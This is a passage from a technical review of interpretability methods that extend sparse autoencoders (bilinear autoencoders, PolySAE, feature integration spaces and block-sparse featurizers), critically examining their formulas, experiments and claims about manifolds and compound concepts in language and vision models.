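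These examples come from a much larger collection. The viewer samples points from about 8 million tokens with a probability that grows as the fourth power of activation strength, so a token with twice the strength is sixteen times as likely to appear. Without a rule like this, the many weak activations near the centre would hide everything else. But the rule can make a continuous cloud look like separate clusters by leaving out the points in between. Dooms and Gauderis warn about such an "illusory gap" in one of their plots, which included only the strongest activations.

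Dooms and colleagues also show six latents that they picked by index instead of appearance. They took the first few, skipping two that were active on too many tokens, as about 10% of all latents are. Two of the six are mainly linear, and the other four look more like clusters. They describe none of the six as a smooth curve or surface. Six latents are too few to estimate how common each kind is, but clusters may well be more common than manifolds in the sense used for weekdays or character counts.

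In the 2025 study, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups of latents in Qwen3-0.6B and found nonlinear structure in roughly half. The most striking plots show an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and an off-centre triangle for different senses of "new". But they chose groups whose latents interacted strongly, so the proportion among all latents could be much lower. They published the most interesting plots from about an hour of searching.

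### Stability across training runs

If the latents correspond to real structure in Qwen, different autoencoders should find similar ones. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the weight of the sparsity penalty. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize total similarity. The paired latents agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces that each autoencoder's latents span together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

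The second comparison treats each autoencoder as a single linear map on the lifted space. Write each latent's matrix as one long row and stack the rows into a matrix W. The reconstruction is then X̂ = AX, where A = WᵀW. Dooms and Gauderis define the similarity of two autoencoders as

2⟨A, A′⟩/(‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

which equals 1 only if A and A′ are the same. The matrix A is far too large to write out, but ⟨A, A′⟩ is simply the sum of ⟨Wᵢ, W′ⱼ⟩² over all pairs of one latent from each autoencoder. The order of the latents therefore makes no difference.

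The 2026 version of the formula uses the kernel matrix K = WWᵀ instead of A, which looks like a misprint. K contains only inner products between latents of the same autoencoder. If two autoencoders both have orthogonal latents of length one, K is the identity matrix for each, and the formula gives 1 even if their latents span entirely different subspaces. The 90% figure is meaningful only if the experiments used A, as the accompanying description suggests. It would then be far above chance, because two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces of this lifted space would have a similarity of about 1.6%.

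Two autoencoders can agree as a whole even when their individual latents differ. For example, the three latents that reconstruct a circle exactly include W₂, with value cos 2θ/√2, and W₃, with value sin 2θ/√2. Replacing them with (W₂ + W₃)/√2 and (W₂ − W₃)/√2 leaves A unchanged, so the old and new autoencoders have a similarity of 1. Yet each new latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match among the old ones. With thousands of latents to mix, the matches can be much worse.

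The 2025 results show the same pattern. Plain autoencoders trained from different random seeds were more than 99% similar overall, though this similarity fell considerably between the densest and the sparsest autoencoders. Individual latents scored 0.5 to 0.6, but even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap. Dooms and Gauderis argue that overall agreement matters more, since one can rotate and combine bilinear latents and still analyse them.

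This argument is reasonable for the autoencoder as a whole, but it does not extend to the viewer, which shows latents one at a time. The stable object is a subspace of the lifted space with thousands of dimensions, although Dooms and colleagues describe it as an input subspace. Its stability does not imply that the three directions in the plot for "drug" would reappear in another autoencoder. The latent-by-latent results suggest that many such plots would change, and Dooms and colleagues found that composite latents, the kind in the viewer, varied especially strongly.

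### Other models and missing tests

Dooms and colleagues repeated the reconstruction experiment on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B and got results similar to those for Qwen, though errors were much higher on Llama for both the SAE and the bilinear autoencoders. Llama's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so there were four times as many pairwise products to reconstruct with the same number of latents. In the 2025 study, the plain method also found interpretable latents in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, with errors about 20% higher than on Qwen3.

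All these models are small, and the evidence on scaling up the autoencoders is limited. Dooms and Gauderis trained one larger mixed autoencoder on 256 million tokens, and its error fell steadily to 0.14. An SAE would need an error of about 0.07 on the original activations to match this, by the conversion above.

Neither study checks whether the method recovers a known manifold. The tests Bhalla and colleagues ran on SAEs would also suit bilinear autoencoders. One could also test whether a single composite latent recovers the plane of the weekday ring, if Qwen has such a ring.

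More seriously, neither study changes the activations to see whether the language model uses the structures. One could remove the directions of a composite latent's main eigenvectors and measure how the predictions change, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character-count curve. This would not require turning X̂ back into an activation. Without such a test, we can't rule out that a latent describes a pattern in the activations that has no effect on what the model does.

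Dooms and colleagues name causal tests as the most fruitful next step. They also expect bilinear latents to make steering more reliable, because the weights specify a surface and one can calculate changes that stay on it. This works for a circle in a plane, where keeping the quadratic form constant keeps the activation on the circle. It helps less in higher dimensions. If a curve lies in a five-dimensional subspace, the level set of one quadratic form there usually has four dimensions, so most of it is far from the curve. Staying on the curve would then take several quadratic constraints, or data on where the activations lie.

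Dooms and Gauderis write on their web page for the 2025 version that "these are early days" and that much remains to be verified. No independent group appears to have published a test of bilinear autoencoders by October 2026. The rival approach, which uses groups of directions, already has a follow-up, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026).

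## PolySAE: a sparse autoencoder with a polynomial decoder

A bilinear autoencoder computes each latent as a quadratic function of the activation. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) keep the linear encoder of an ordinary SAE and put the polynomial in the decoder, which multiplies latents together. They are mainly interested in compound meanings rather than curved concepts.

### Compounds and co-occurrence

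Koromilas and colleagues use the word "Starbucks" as their standard example. Suppose an SAE has one latent for stars and another for coffee. When both are active, a linear decoder adds multiples of their two atoms, so the result stays in the plane of those atoms and cannot include a separate direction for the coffee chain. The SAE can learn a dedicated "Starbucks" latent, but then its dictionary doesn't link the word to stars or coffee. Koromilas and colleagues want a decoder whose output leaves this plane when both latents are active, so that it can build the compound from simpler concepts.

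The PolySAE paper argues that a linear model cannot distinguish the compound "Starbucks" from the co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". A polynomial decoder doesn't remove this ambiguity on its own, because it also computes the reconstruction only from the latent values. If a token in a sentence about a film star drinking coffee had the same latent values as "Starbucks", it would get the same reconstruction. Only the encoder can separate the two cases, by giving the latents different strengths or activating other latents. The method should therefore work best for concepts that rarely appear on the same token except as a compound.

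### The polynomial decoder

The encoder produces a sparse code z in the usual way. The decoder compresses this code into a shorter list of numbers,

s = Uᵀz

where U has one row per latent, and its columns are perpendicular and have length one. The reconstruction is then

x̂ = b + C₁s + λ₂C₂s² + λ₃C₃s³

The decoder squares and cubes the first few entries of s. The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map s, the squares and the cubes, respectively, into activation space. The squared and cubed terms have learned weights λ₂ and λ₃. If both weights are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE whose atoms are the columns of C₁Uᵀ.

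Each entry of s is a weighted sum of latents, so its square contains the product of every pair of latents and its cube contains the product of every triple. The decoder therefore doesn't need to store a separate vector for each pair, and 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs. In the version for GPT-2 small, s has 768 entries and the decoder squares and cubes only 64 of them, so all the pairs' contributions lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

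An ordinary SAE of this size has 25.2 million parameters. PolySAE adds 0.69 million, or 2.7%: 768² for C₁, 2 × 64 × 768 for C₂ and C₃ together, and two for the weights. Training took 20% longer on GPT-2 small.

### One pair of latents

A small example shows what the quadratic term does. Let the atom for "star" be (1, 0, 0) and the atom for "coffee" (0, 1, 0), with strengths z₁ and z₂. Suppose the decoder squares a single entry, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, and writes the result along (0, 0, 1) with λ₂ = 1. Leaving out the cubic term, the third coordinate of the reconstruction is

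(0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂)² = 0.36z₁² + 0.96z₁z₂ + 0.64z₂²

When each active feature has a strength of one, "star" alone gives (1, 0, 0.36), "coffee" alone gives (0, 1, 0.64), and both together give (1, 1, 1.96). The two separate reconstructions add up to only 1.00 in the third coordinate, so the interaction contributes the other 0.96.

The decoder also includes the square of each latent on its own. It can cancel these squares by using two entries with opposite output directions, since ½(z₁ + z₂)² − ½(z₁ − z₂)² = 2z₁z₂. If they remain, a single latent no longer traces a straight ray. As its strength t increases, its contribution follows

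td + t²q + t³r

where d is its atom and q and r come from the quadratic and cubic terms. This curve can bend through three dimensions, so one PolySAE latent could in principle follow an open curve such as a timeline. Koromilas and colleagues tested compound words and phrases, however, and not known manifolds.

### Better probes, similar reconstruction

The researchers trained PolySAEs and matching SAEs on activations from four language models, in TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. Each had 16,384 latents, with sparsity set to 64 active latents per token. The researchers evaluated them on six text-classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a parliamentary speech or the profession in a short biography. For each class, they picked the latent whose average value differed most between texts inside and outside the class, and fitted a classifier to that latent alone.

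These are the averages over the three versions:

| Model | F1, SAE | F1, PolySAE | Squared error, SAE | Squared error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

The average gain in F1 is about 8 percentage points. It is smallest for Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models, where the TopK version of PolySAE gained 0.7 points. The advantage also shrinks when the classifier can use more latents. The gains that Koromilas and colleagues report for using five latents instead of one imply an average advantage of 5.5 points, and a 7-point lead for the TopK SAE over PolySAE on Gemma. Part of the one-latent advantage therefore arises because the SAE spreads the same information over several latents.

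They also compared the distributions of latent values for texts inside and outside each class. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. This distance was roughly two to ten times as large for PolySAE. But doubling all of a latent's values also doubles the distance, without separating the classes any better. PolySAE's formulas do not fix the length of its atoms, so its latents could simply be on a larger scale.

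PolySAE's reconstruction error was slightly higher than the SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. The two kinds of reconstruction had almost the same effect on the language model's predictions when they replaced the original activations.

This result is disappointing for a decoder designed to capture what a linear one misses. Since PolySAE can set λ₂ and λ₃ to zero, the best PolySAE cannot have a higher error than the best SAE of the same size. If compounds accounted for much of the SAE's error, the extra terms should have reduced it. Either compounds account for little of the error, or the SAEs already represent most of them with dedicated latents, or training fails to find the useful interactions.

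### Interactions or a different way of training

The classifiers use only the latent values, which come from the linear encoder, so the polynomial terms can improve F1 only indirectly, by changing which latents training produces. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interactions account for the effects of context, so each latent can still represent one meaning. This is plausible, because a "star" latent that interacts with a "coffee" latent would be less likely to switch off on "Starbucks", as it might under absorption.

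Extra capacity probably doesn't explain the gain. PolySAE's additional parameters would add only about 450 latents to an ordinary SAE, and PolySAE kept its advantage across dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 latents.

However, PolySAE also changes the linear part of the decoder. It splits the dictionary into the factors C₁ and U, and makes the columns of U perpendicular again after every training step. In a test on GPT-2 small, a polynomial decoder without the low ranks or the perpendicular columns had an F1 of 76.0. Adding low ranks reduced this to 75.0, and then making the columns perpendicular raised it to 77.9 without adding interactions.

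The ordinary TopK SAE scored 67.1, so the first of these versions already had most of the improvement. But all three versions have polynomial terms. The experiments don't include a PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero, which would keep the new factors and training procedure but remove the interactions. They show that PolySAE produces better single-latent classifiers, but not how much the interactions contribute.

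### Do the interactions track co-occurrence?

A learned interaction would be less interesting if it only reflected how often two latents are active together. Koromilas and colleagues therefore compared the strength of each interaction with the number of tokens on which both latents were active, using one million web texts and the TopK PolySAE for GPT-2 small. They measured strength as λ₂ times the length of the vector that the quadratic term assigns to the pair, which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in the example above.

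The correlation between the interaction strengths and co-occurrence counts was only 0.06, while the covariance between an ordinary SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with their co-occurrence counts. This baseline is not very informative, because covariance and co-occurrence counts both come from the activations and are bound to be related, whereas the interaction strengths come from the weights. Random weights would presumably also give a correlation near zero. The result is evidence that the interactions don't simply copy co-occurrence frequencies, but it does not establish that they represent compounds.

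The examples are more suggestive. A latent for "genetic" interacts with one for "mod" in "genetically-modified". In a sentence about weight training, a latent for diet and fitness interacts with one for trains and railways, which may correct the reconstruction for a word with two meanings.

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the typical tokens for each pair of latents, along with texts in which both latents were active. The model rated how well the texts matched the combined concept. Of 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. But texts that activate both latents will often match the combined concept even if the decoder has learned no interaction between them. A fairer test would compare these ratings with those for pairs that are active together equally often but interact weakly.

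### Steering and attribution

In an ordinary SAE, removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of its atom. In PolySAE, the direction of the change can depend on how strongly that latent and the others are active. In the small example, removing "star" subtracts (1, 0, 0.36) if "coffee" is inactive but (1, 0, 1.32) if it is active. Doubling both strengths doubles the first two coordinates and quadruples the third.

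This complicates attribution, which divides an effect among the latents that caused it. One could split the interaction's 0.96 equally between "star" and "coffee", or treat the pair as a separate cause. With 64 active latents, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Because the ranks are low, the total takes little computation, but it can still be hard to explain in terms of individual latents.

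Steering has the same difficulty, since the effect of changing one latent's value depends on the context. Koromilas and colleagues avoided this in their steering test by using only the linear atoms. For each of 27 compound concepts, they added the sum of two atoms to GPT-2's activations at every token and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's atoms improved the word's rank compared with no steering for 230 of 324 concept-prompt pairs, and worked better than the SAE's atoms for 21 of the 27 concepts.

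For example, steering with "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 complete a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". Steering with the SAE's atoms produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", which is also a Canadian oil pipeline.

The steering test does not support the researchers' conclusion that the learned interaction directions can steer the model, because the steering vector contains no interaction term and lies in the plane of the two atoms. If anything, the result shows that adding two directions is sometimes enough to evoke a compound. The concepts tested also came from examples the researchers had selected to illustrate PolySAE, which probably favoured its atoms.

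### Claflin's feature integration

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) also adds products of latents to an SAE. An earlier version (2025) appeared before PolySAE. The idea is that a network stores both which concepts are present and how they combine. For instance, "surprise" has different implications next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis".

The design adds a neural factorization machine, which He and Chua (2017), in *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics*, developed for making predictions from long lists of mostly absent features. Each latent i has a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers, and the machine calculates

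½[(Σ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (zᵢvᵢ)²]

where the squares are again entry by entry. This equals the sum of zᵢzⱼ(vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) over all pairs of different latents. Unlike PolySAE's quadratic term, it contains no squares of single latents. A small network turns the result into a correction to the SAE's reconstruction, and a separate linear part adds a second correction.

Claflin tested this on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 50,000 latents with 1,024 active at a time. Training all the parts together on five million tokens gave a reconstruction error of 0.162, about 41% lower than the SAE's 0.275. It also roughly halved the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

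Most of this improvement comes from the linear part, which reduced the divergence by 50.9% on its own. The multiplicative part alone reduced it by 8.6%, and the two together reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the multiplicative part to the linear part gained about one percentage point.

The linear part maps the latents to a vector in activation space, as the SAE's decoder already does. The sum of two linear maps is also linear, so if both receive the same latents, as Claflin's formulas indicate, adding the linear part cannot express anything that an ordinary decoder could not. The gain may instead come from easier training. With the Adam optimiser, two matrices that receive the same gradient can change their sum about twice as fast as one matrix, which could matter in a run of only five million tokens.

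Claflin also tested whether the interactions affect the model's output, using an earlier version in which the machine learned to predict the errors of a trained SAE. A second SAE, trained on the machine's internal values, provided 7,500 latents. Claflin chose the one most sensitive to combinations of formality and emotion in texts written for the purpose, and fixed it at several values. The effect on words such as "therefore", "devastated" and "totally" depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027), while fixing a latent insensitive to these combinations had no systematic effect. This is modest evidence because it concerns one latent selected from thousands. Claflin could not say what such latents mean in ordinary text, where they responded most strongly to punctuation and words such as "that".

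## Block-sparse featurizers: groups of directions as the basic unit

Bilinear autoencoders and PolySAE go beyond single directions by multiplying projections or latents together. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) is an SAE that instead groups its atoms into blocks and applies its sparsity rule to whole blocks, without such products. Each activation uses only a few blocks, but the coordinates within those blocks can take any values. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built three versions at the interpretability company Goodfire and tested them on image models.

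### Why sparsity should apply to blocks

The method starts from the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds. Fel and colleagues add the assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions, where b is small. Let the columns of D_g be b perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of manifold g. Any point on the manifold is then D_g z_g for some list z_g of b coordinates, and

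x = Σ D_g z_g + noise, where most of the z_g are zero

To recover the code from x, one has to find out which manifolds are present and where on each of them the activation lies. Suppose that each block is active with probability π, independently of the others, and that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume V. An inactive block then contributes a factor of 1 − π to the probability of the code. An active block contributes π/V, wherever in the ball its coordinates lie. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², taking logarithms shows that the most probable code minimises

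½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π)

Each active block therefore counts once toward sparsity, whatever the values of its coordinates. An ordinary SAE instead counts every active direction separately, and Fel and colleagues regard tiling as the predictable result.

This argument supports subspaces rather than manifolds in particular. It assumes a distribution that fills a solid ball, and the derivation doesn't use curvature. A BSF can find the plane that contains a ring, but the block can also represent the ring's centre and points far outside the ring, so researchers still have to describe the curve within the block.

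### Three versions

All three versions reconstruct the activation as x̂ = Σ D_g z_g. They differ in how they compute the code:

| Version | Encoder | Selection rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | u_g = E_g x + c_g | keep the k blocks with the largest ‖u_g‖ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Grassmannian | u_g = γD_gᵀx | keep the k blocks with the largest ‖u_g‖ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Group Lasso | u_g = E_g x + c_g | shorten each u_g by θ_g, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ‖z_g‖ |

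The selection rules depend only on the length of a block's coordinate vector because the block's axes are arbitrary. Rotating the axes and adjusting the coordinates to match gives the same point and leaves the length unchanged. For the same reason, the featurizers don't use a ReLU, which would confine a block to one corner of its subspace.

The vanilla version is closest to a TopK SAE. The Grassmannian version, named after the space whose points are subspaces, uses its decoder as its encoder, with one learned number γ to correct the scale. Training makes the columns of each D_g perpendicular again every 20 steps. Apart from the factor γ², the squared length of u_g is xᵀD_gD_gᵀx, which is a composite latent with equal eigenvalues. The BSF keeps the coordinates of u_g as well as this number.

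In the Group Lasso version, a block (3, 4) with a threshold of 1 becomes (2.4, 3.2), so its length falls from 5 to 4 and its direction stays the same. The penalty applies only while more blocks are active than intended. All three versions also have an auxiliary loss, which trains the k runner-up blocks to reconstruct the error left by the selected ones.

Choosing variables in groups is a much older idea than SAEs. Yuan and Lin's group lasso dates from 2006, and Eldar and Bölcskei analysed the recovery of block-sparse signals in 2009. In vision science, Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) learned groups of filters from natural images and pooled the energy of each group. Like the response of a complex cell in the visual cortex, the pooled value indicates that an edge is present but not its exact phase. Fel and colleagues keep the coordinates within each group, which this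 pooling discards.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, tori and helices. Each data point was the sum of four factors. Storing all the factors separately would take almost 240 dimensions, so they are in superposition, unlike the factors in the artificial data of Bhalla and colleagues.

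They matched each factor with the block that best predicted its presence and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the factor's contribution. The three BSFs had average R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, and the best possible score was about 0.99. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms per factor as the factor had dimensions.

A method called MFA, which also uses subspaces, scored only 0.38. It treats each activation as coming from one region, so it cannot represent a sum of points from several regions. Summing the contributions from the subspaces MFA had already learned raised the score to 0.88. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining subspaces by addition.

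These scores come from the best settings in a sweep. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested a Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks on similar data and found an average R² of 0.77. An SAE scored 0.36, or 0.65 after its latents were grouped by how they fired. When the factors were correlated, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the BSF's stayed at 0.77.

The BSF's main fault was splitting some manifolds across two blocks, which captured nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Different manifolds split in different training runs, and cutting the number of blocks to 128, one per factor, did not help. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every factor split. This matters in practice because nobody knows how many factors are active in a real activation. A modified selection rule, Tournament Top-K, stops blocks with overlapping subspaces from being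 active together. It raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

### Counting the bits

Real activations have no known factors to recover, and reconstruction improves whenever a BSF has larger blocks, more blocks or more active blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths. They trained 288 featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The block size ranged from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64.

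The accuracy a description needs was estimated by rounding the activations more and more coarsely and passing them to fixed linear probes. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. The main comparison allows an error of 20% of the variance, which corresponds to an R² of 0.8.

The description length of an activation has four parts:

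- the list of active blocks, which takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G
- the coordinates within those blocks
- the residual x − x̂, coded to the same accuracy
- the dictionary, with its cost divided among all the tokens

A coordinate with variance s² takes about ½log₂(s²/δ) bits if the allowed error is δ, and none if s² is smaller than δ. For example, a variance 16 times the allowed error takes two bits. Because the description includes the residual, every featurizer describes the activation equally well, and only the number of bits differs.

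Blocks should save the most bits in specifying which units are active. Specifying 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of atoms and active coordinates has 96 active atoms out of 24,576, which take about 902 bits to specify.

With the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and these were shorter than those from single directions for every number of blocks and active blocks. But these comparisons keep G and k fixed as the block size changes, so listing the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every size. A BSF with three-dimensional blocks also has three times as many atoms as the SAE it is compared with. Its description is shorter because its smaller residual saves more bits than its extra coordinates add, and the saving from 902 to 298 bits does not contribute.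 A comparison at equal numbers of atoms would test the argument more directly.

The baseline also differs from a standard SAE. It is the same featurizer with a block size of one, so its latents can be negative, and in the Grassmannian case its encoder and decoder share weights. In the vanilla version, where the encoder has its own weights, the best block size was two or three in some settings and one in others, where larger blocks gave no improvement. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

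The count also doesn't account for curvature. Encoding a point on a circle of radius one by its two coordinates takes about 5.6 bits, if the allowed squared error is 0.01 per coordinate. Encoding only the angle would take about 3.7 bits for the same accuracy.

### Looking inside a block

In a photograph of a rabbit, one SAE latent responds to the ears and another to the face. Two BSF blocks make the same division, but the position within the face block also separates the nose from the eyes. Fel and colleagues use a block's length to measure whether its concept is present. They then apply PCA to the block's contributions and colour each image patch by its coordinates on the first three principal components.

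Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, show other examples, such as a block whose coordinates vary from the bottom of an arch to the top, and another whose coordinates vary from wrist to fingertips. These pictures are weak evidence on their own because neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations, so colouring almost any subspace this way would probably produce some smooth variation.

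The best-tested example is in InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. SAE latents also respond to particular orientations and together cover all of them. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that stayed active at every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed path. They decomposed this path into loops that go round once, twice and three times per rotation and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. When they passed a simple circle plus random noise through the same block, the second and third loops almost disappeared, so these two loops come from the network. The second loop may explain why some known neurons respond identically to a curve and its 180° rotation.

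This analysis needed images with known orientations, because the block alone did not reveal the loops. In a similar test on DINOv3, the researchers rendered twelve 3D objects while moving the sun. The length of one block followed the brightness of the scene, and another block tracked the cast shadow, whatever the object. They say an SAE would split lighting across many directions, but the block's length is a single number, so an ordinary latent might also have tracked brightness.

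Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single SAE latents. However, the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, which isn't possible with a single latent.

They also steered SDXL, a model that generates images from text. Fixing a "pretzel" block at different values during four steps of generation produced pretzels with different twists. To move around the blocks for hats and coffee, they first fitted a grid of points to the activations in each block, using a method called a Kohonen map. The grid describes the surface that the activations form, which the block alone does not. Stepping from one grid point to the next changed the images gradually, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The evidence is sample images, with no measured comparison to SAE steering.

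### How large should a block be?

A manifold has to split across several blocks if each is too small, but a block that is too large takes more bits to encode and may combine unrelated concepts. To find out how many dimensions concepts need, Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each block's coordinates, which is their total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Stable rank ranges from one, when a block uses only one direction, to b, when it uses all b directions equally. The average levelled off near three, even for blocks of 16 dimensions, and the researchers conclude that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

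This depends heavily on the measure. If the loops in the curve block are round, its strongest direction carries about 29% of the variance, so its stable rank is about 3.4. Yet the first three loops span six dimensions and still leave out 11% of the variance. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, an entropy-based measure that gives weak directions more weight. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions with 16-dimensional blocks, it was 60% to 66% of the block size, or about ten. Most blocks therefore seem to have a few strong directions and many weaker ones. Neither measure gives the intrinsic dimension, which is one for the curve block.

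*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports several failed attempts to mix block sizes, which seems natural because concepts differ in dimension. Larger blocks have larger norms, so they were selected too often. Correcting for size favored one-dimensional blocks instead. A good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than a uniform BSF, but training did not find it. With a uniform size of three, up to three unrelated line segments sometimes shared a block.

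Even with a suitable block size, a concept may be spread over several blocks. In brief tests on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, the same follow-up had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen feature. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses outlines of labelled objects to initialise and train the blocks. Language models judged whether pairs of the image regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. They judged that 93% of pairs did for the guided blocks, compared with 68% for a vanilla BSF trained with the same object losses. Both had only 75 blocks to represent everything in DINOv3, so some mixing of concepts was inevitable.

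### Smooth curves or convex regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), an earlier study of DINO by a team that included Fel, proposes a different geometry, in which activations are sums of points from convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, like a filled triangle but unlike a ring. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so the corners can serve as landmarks for describing the other points. The study also reported traces of lighting and shadow in DINO's register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no image patch.

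Attention gives one reason to expect such regions, since a layer adds up the weighted averages from several heads.

The two proposals differ on whether a blend of two possible activations is also possible. A sum of convex regions is convex, so it contains the midpoint between any two of its points. A sum of curves is usually not convex. For example, two circles in perpendicular planes add up to the surface of a torus, and the midpoint between two points on that surface normally lies off it.

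We cannot use a BSF to decide between these proposals, because its blocks can hold either shape. If anything, its derivation fits a filled region better than a thin curve, because it uses a solid ball, which is convex. Fel and colleagues describe typical blocks in image models as dense, connected clouds, which also seem closer to filled regions. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the clearest example of a thin curve.

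### Block sparsity in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language less well, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or unfold over time. At about the same time, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a very similar method, SASA, to GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. There seem to be no later applications to language models.

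Dalili and Mahdavi first prove a lower bound on tiling. If a feature fills part of a sphere in d dimensions and an SAE can use only k < d atoms for it at a time, the number of atoms needed for an error of ε grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

When only one atom can be active at a time, halving the error takes about twice as many atoms for a circle and four times as many for a three-dimensional feature. If d atoms can be active together, d atoms are enough for a d-dimensional feature.

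SASA selects groups by length, as the vanilla BSF does, and adds a penalty that shrinks the directions a group hardly needs. In a test with known features, the penalty reduced the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, so it only partly solves the problem of block size. In GPT-2, SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. The SAEs had the same number of atoms and about the same number of active coordinates:

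| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA reduces absorption considerably, but it loses about four times as much of the model's performance as the best SAE does, and its groups are harder to summarise in words. The test of telling family members apart, such as identifying which weekday a token names, is probably biased towards SASA. The SAE could use up to six latents, but these were chosen for how well they detect the family as a whole. A latent that fires only on "Monday" would do badly on that criterion, even though the test requires latents like it.

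The groups also do not correspond one-to-one with manifolds. In Mistral, one group contains the complete ring of months, but eight groups respond to month names, and the two strongest account for only 67% of the total response. In GPT-2, a single group holds days, months, years and seasons in separate regions.

Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on the groups in Mistral. Removing the month group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, and adding a vector from that group raised it from 6% to 79% on other prompts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The subspace is therefore important for producing month names, although the remaining 41% suggests that other directions carry some of the information. These interventions change the probability of a month name, but they do not move the activation around the ring inside the group.

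## The methods compared with sparse autoencoders

The bilinear autoencoder, PolySAE and the block-sparse featurizer (BSF) each change a different part of an SAE. All three are trained on activations, so the rows below on weights and data describe what a researcher can learn from a trained dictionary.

| | SAE | Bilinear autoencoder | PolySAE | BSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | a direction | a matrix, ideally with few important directions | a direction, plus shared terms for pairs and triples | a subspace of b directions |
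| Nonlinearity | threshold or top-k rule in the encoder | products of projections in the encoder | SAE encoder, then squares and cubes in the decoder | selection of blocks by length |
| Rebuilds | x | xxᵀ | x | x |
| Weights alone give | atoms and the angles between them | each latent's directions and level sets | atoms, and the size and direction of each interaction | which directions form a unit |
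| Data still needed for | when latents fire and which belong together | where activations lie relative to a level set | when latents fire together and what the pair means | the curve inside a block |
| Training cost | baseline | 15 minutes on a gaming card for 1,024 dimensions; grows with the square of the number of latents | 2.7% more weights and 20% more time on GPT-2 small | as many weights as an SAE with the same number of atoms, or about half if encoder and decoder share them |

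The overheads were measured on different models and amounts of text, so they show only roughly how much each design adds. No design gives a concept's curve from the weights alone, though a bilinear latent at least specifies a surface.

### The unit circle in all four designs

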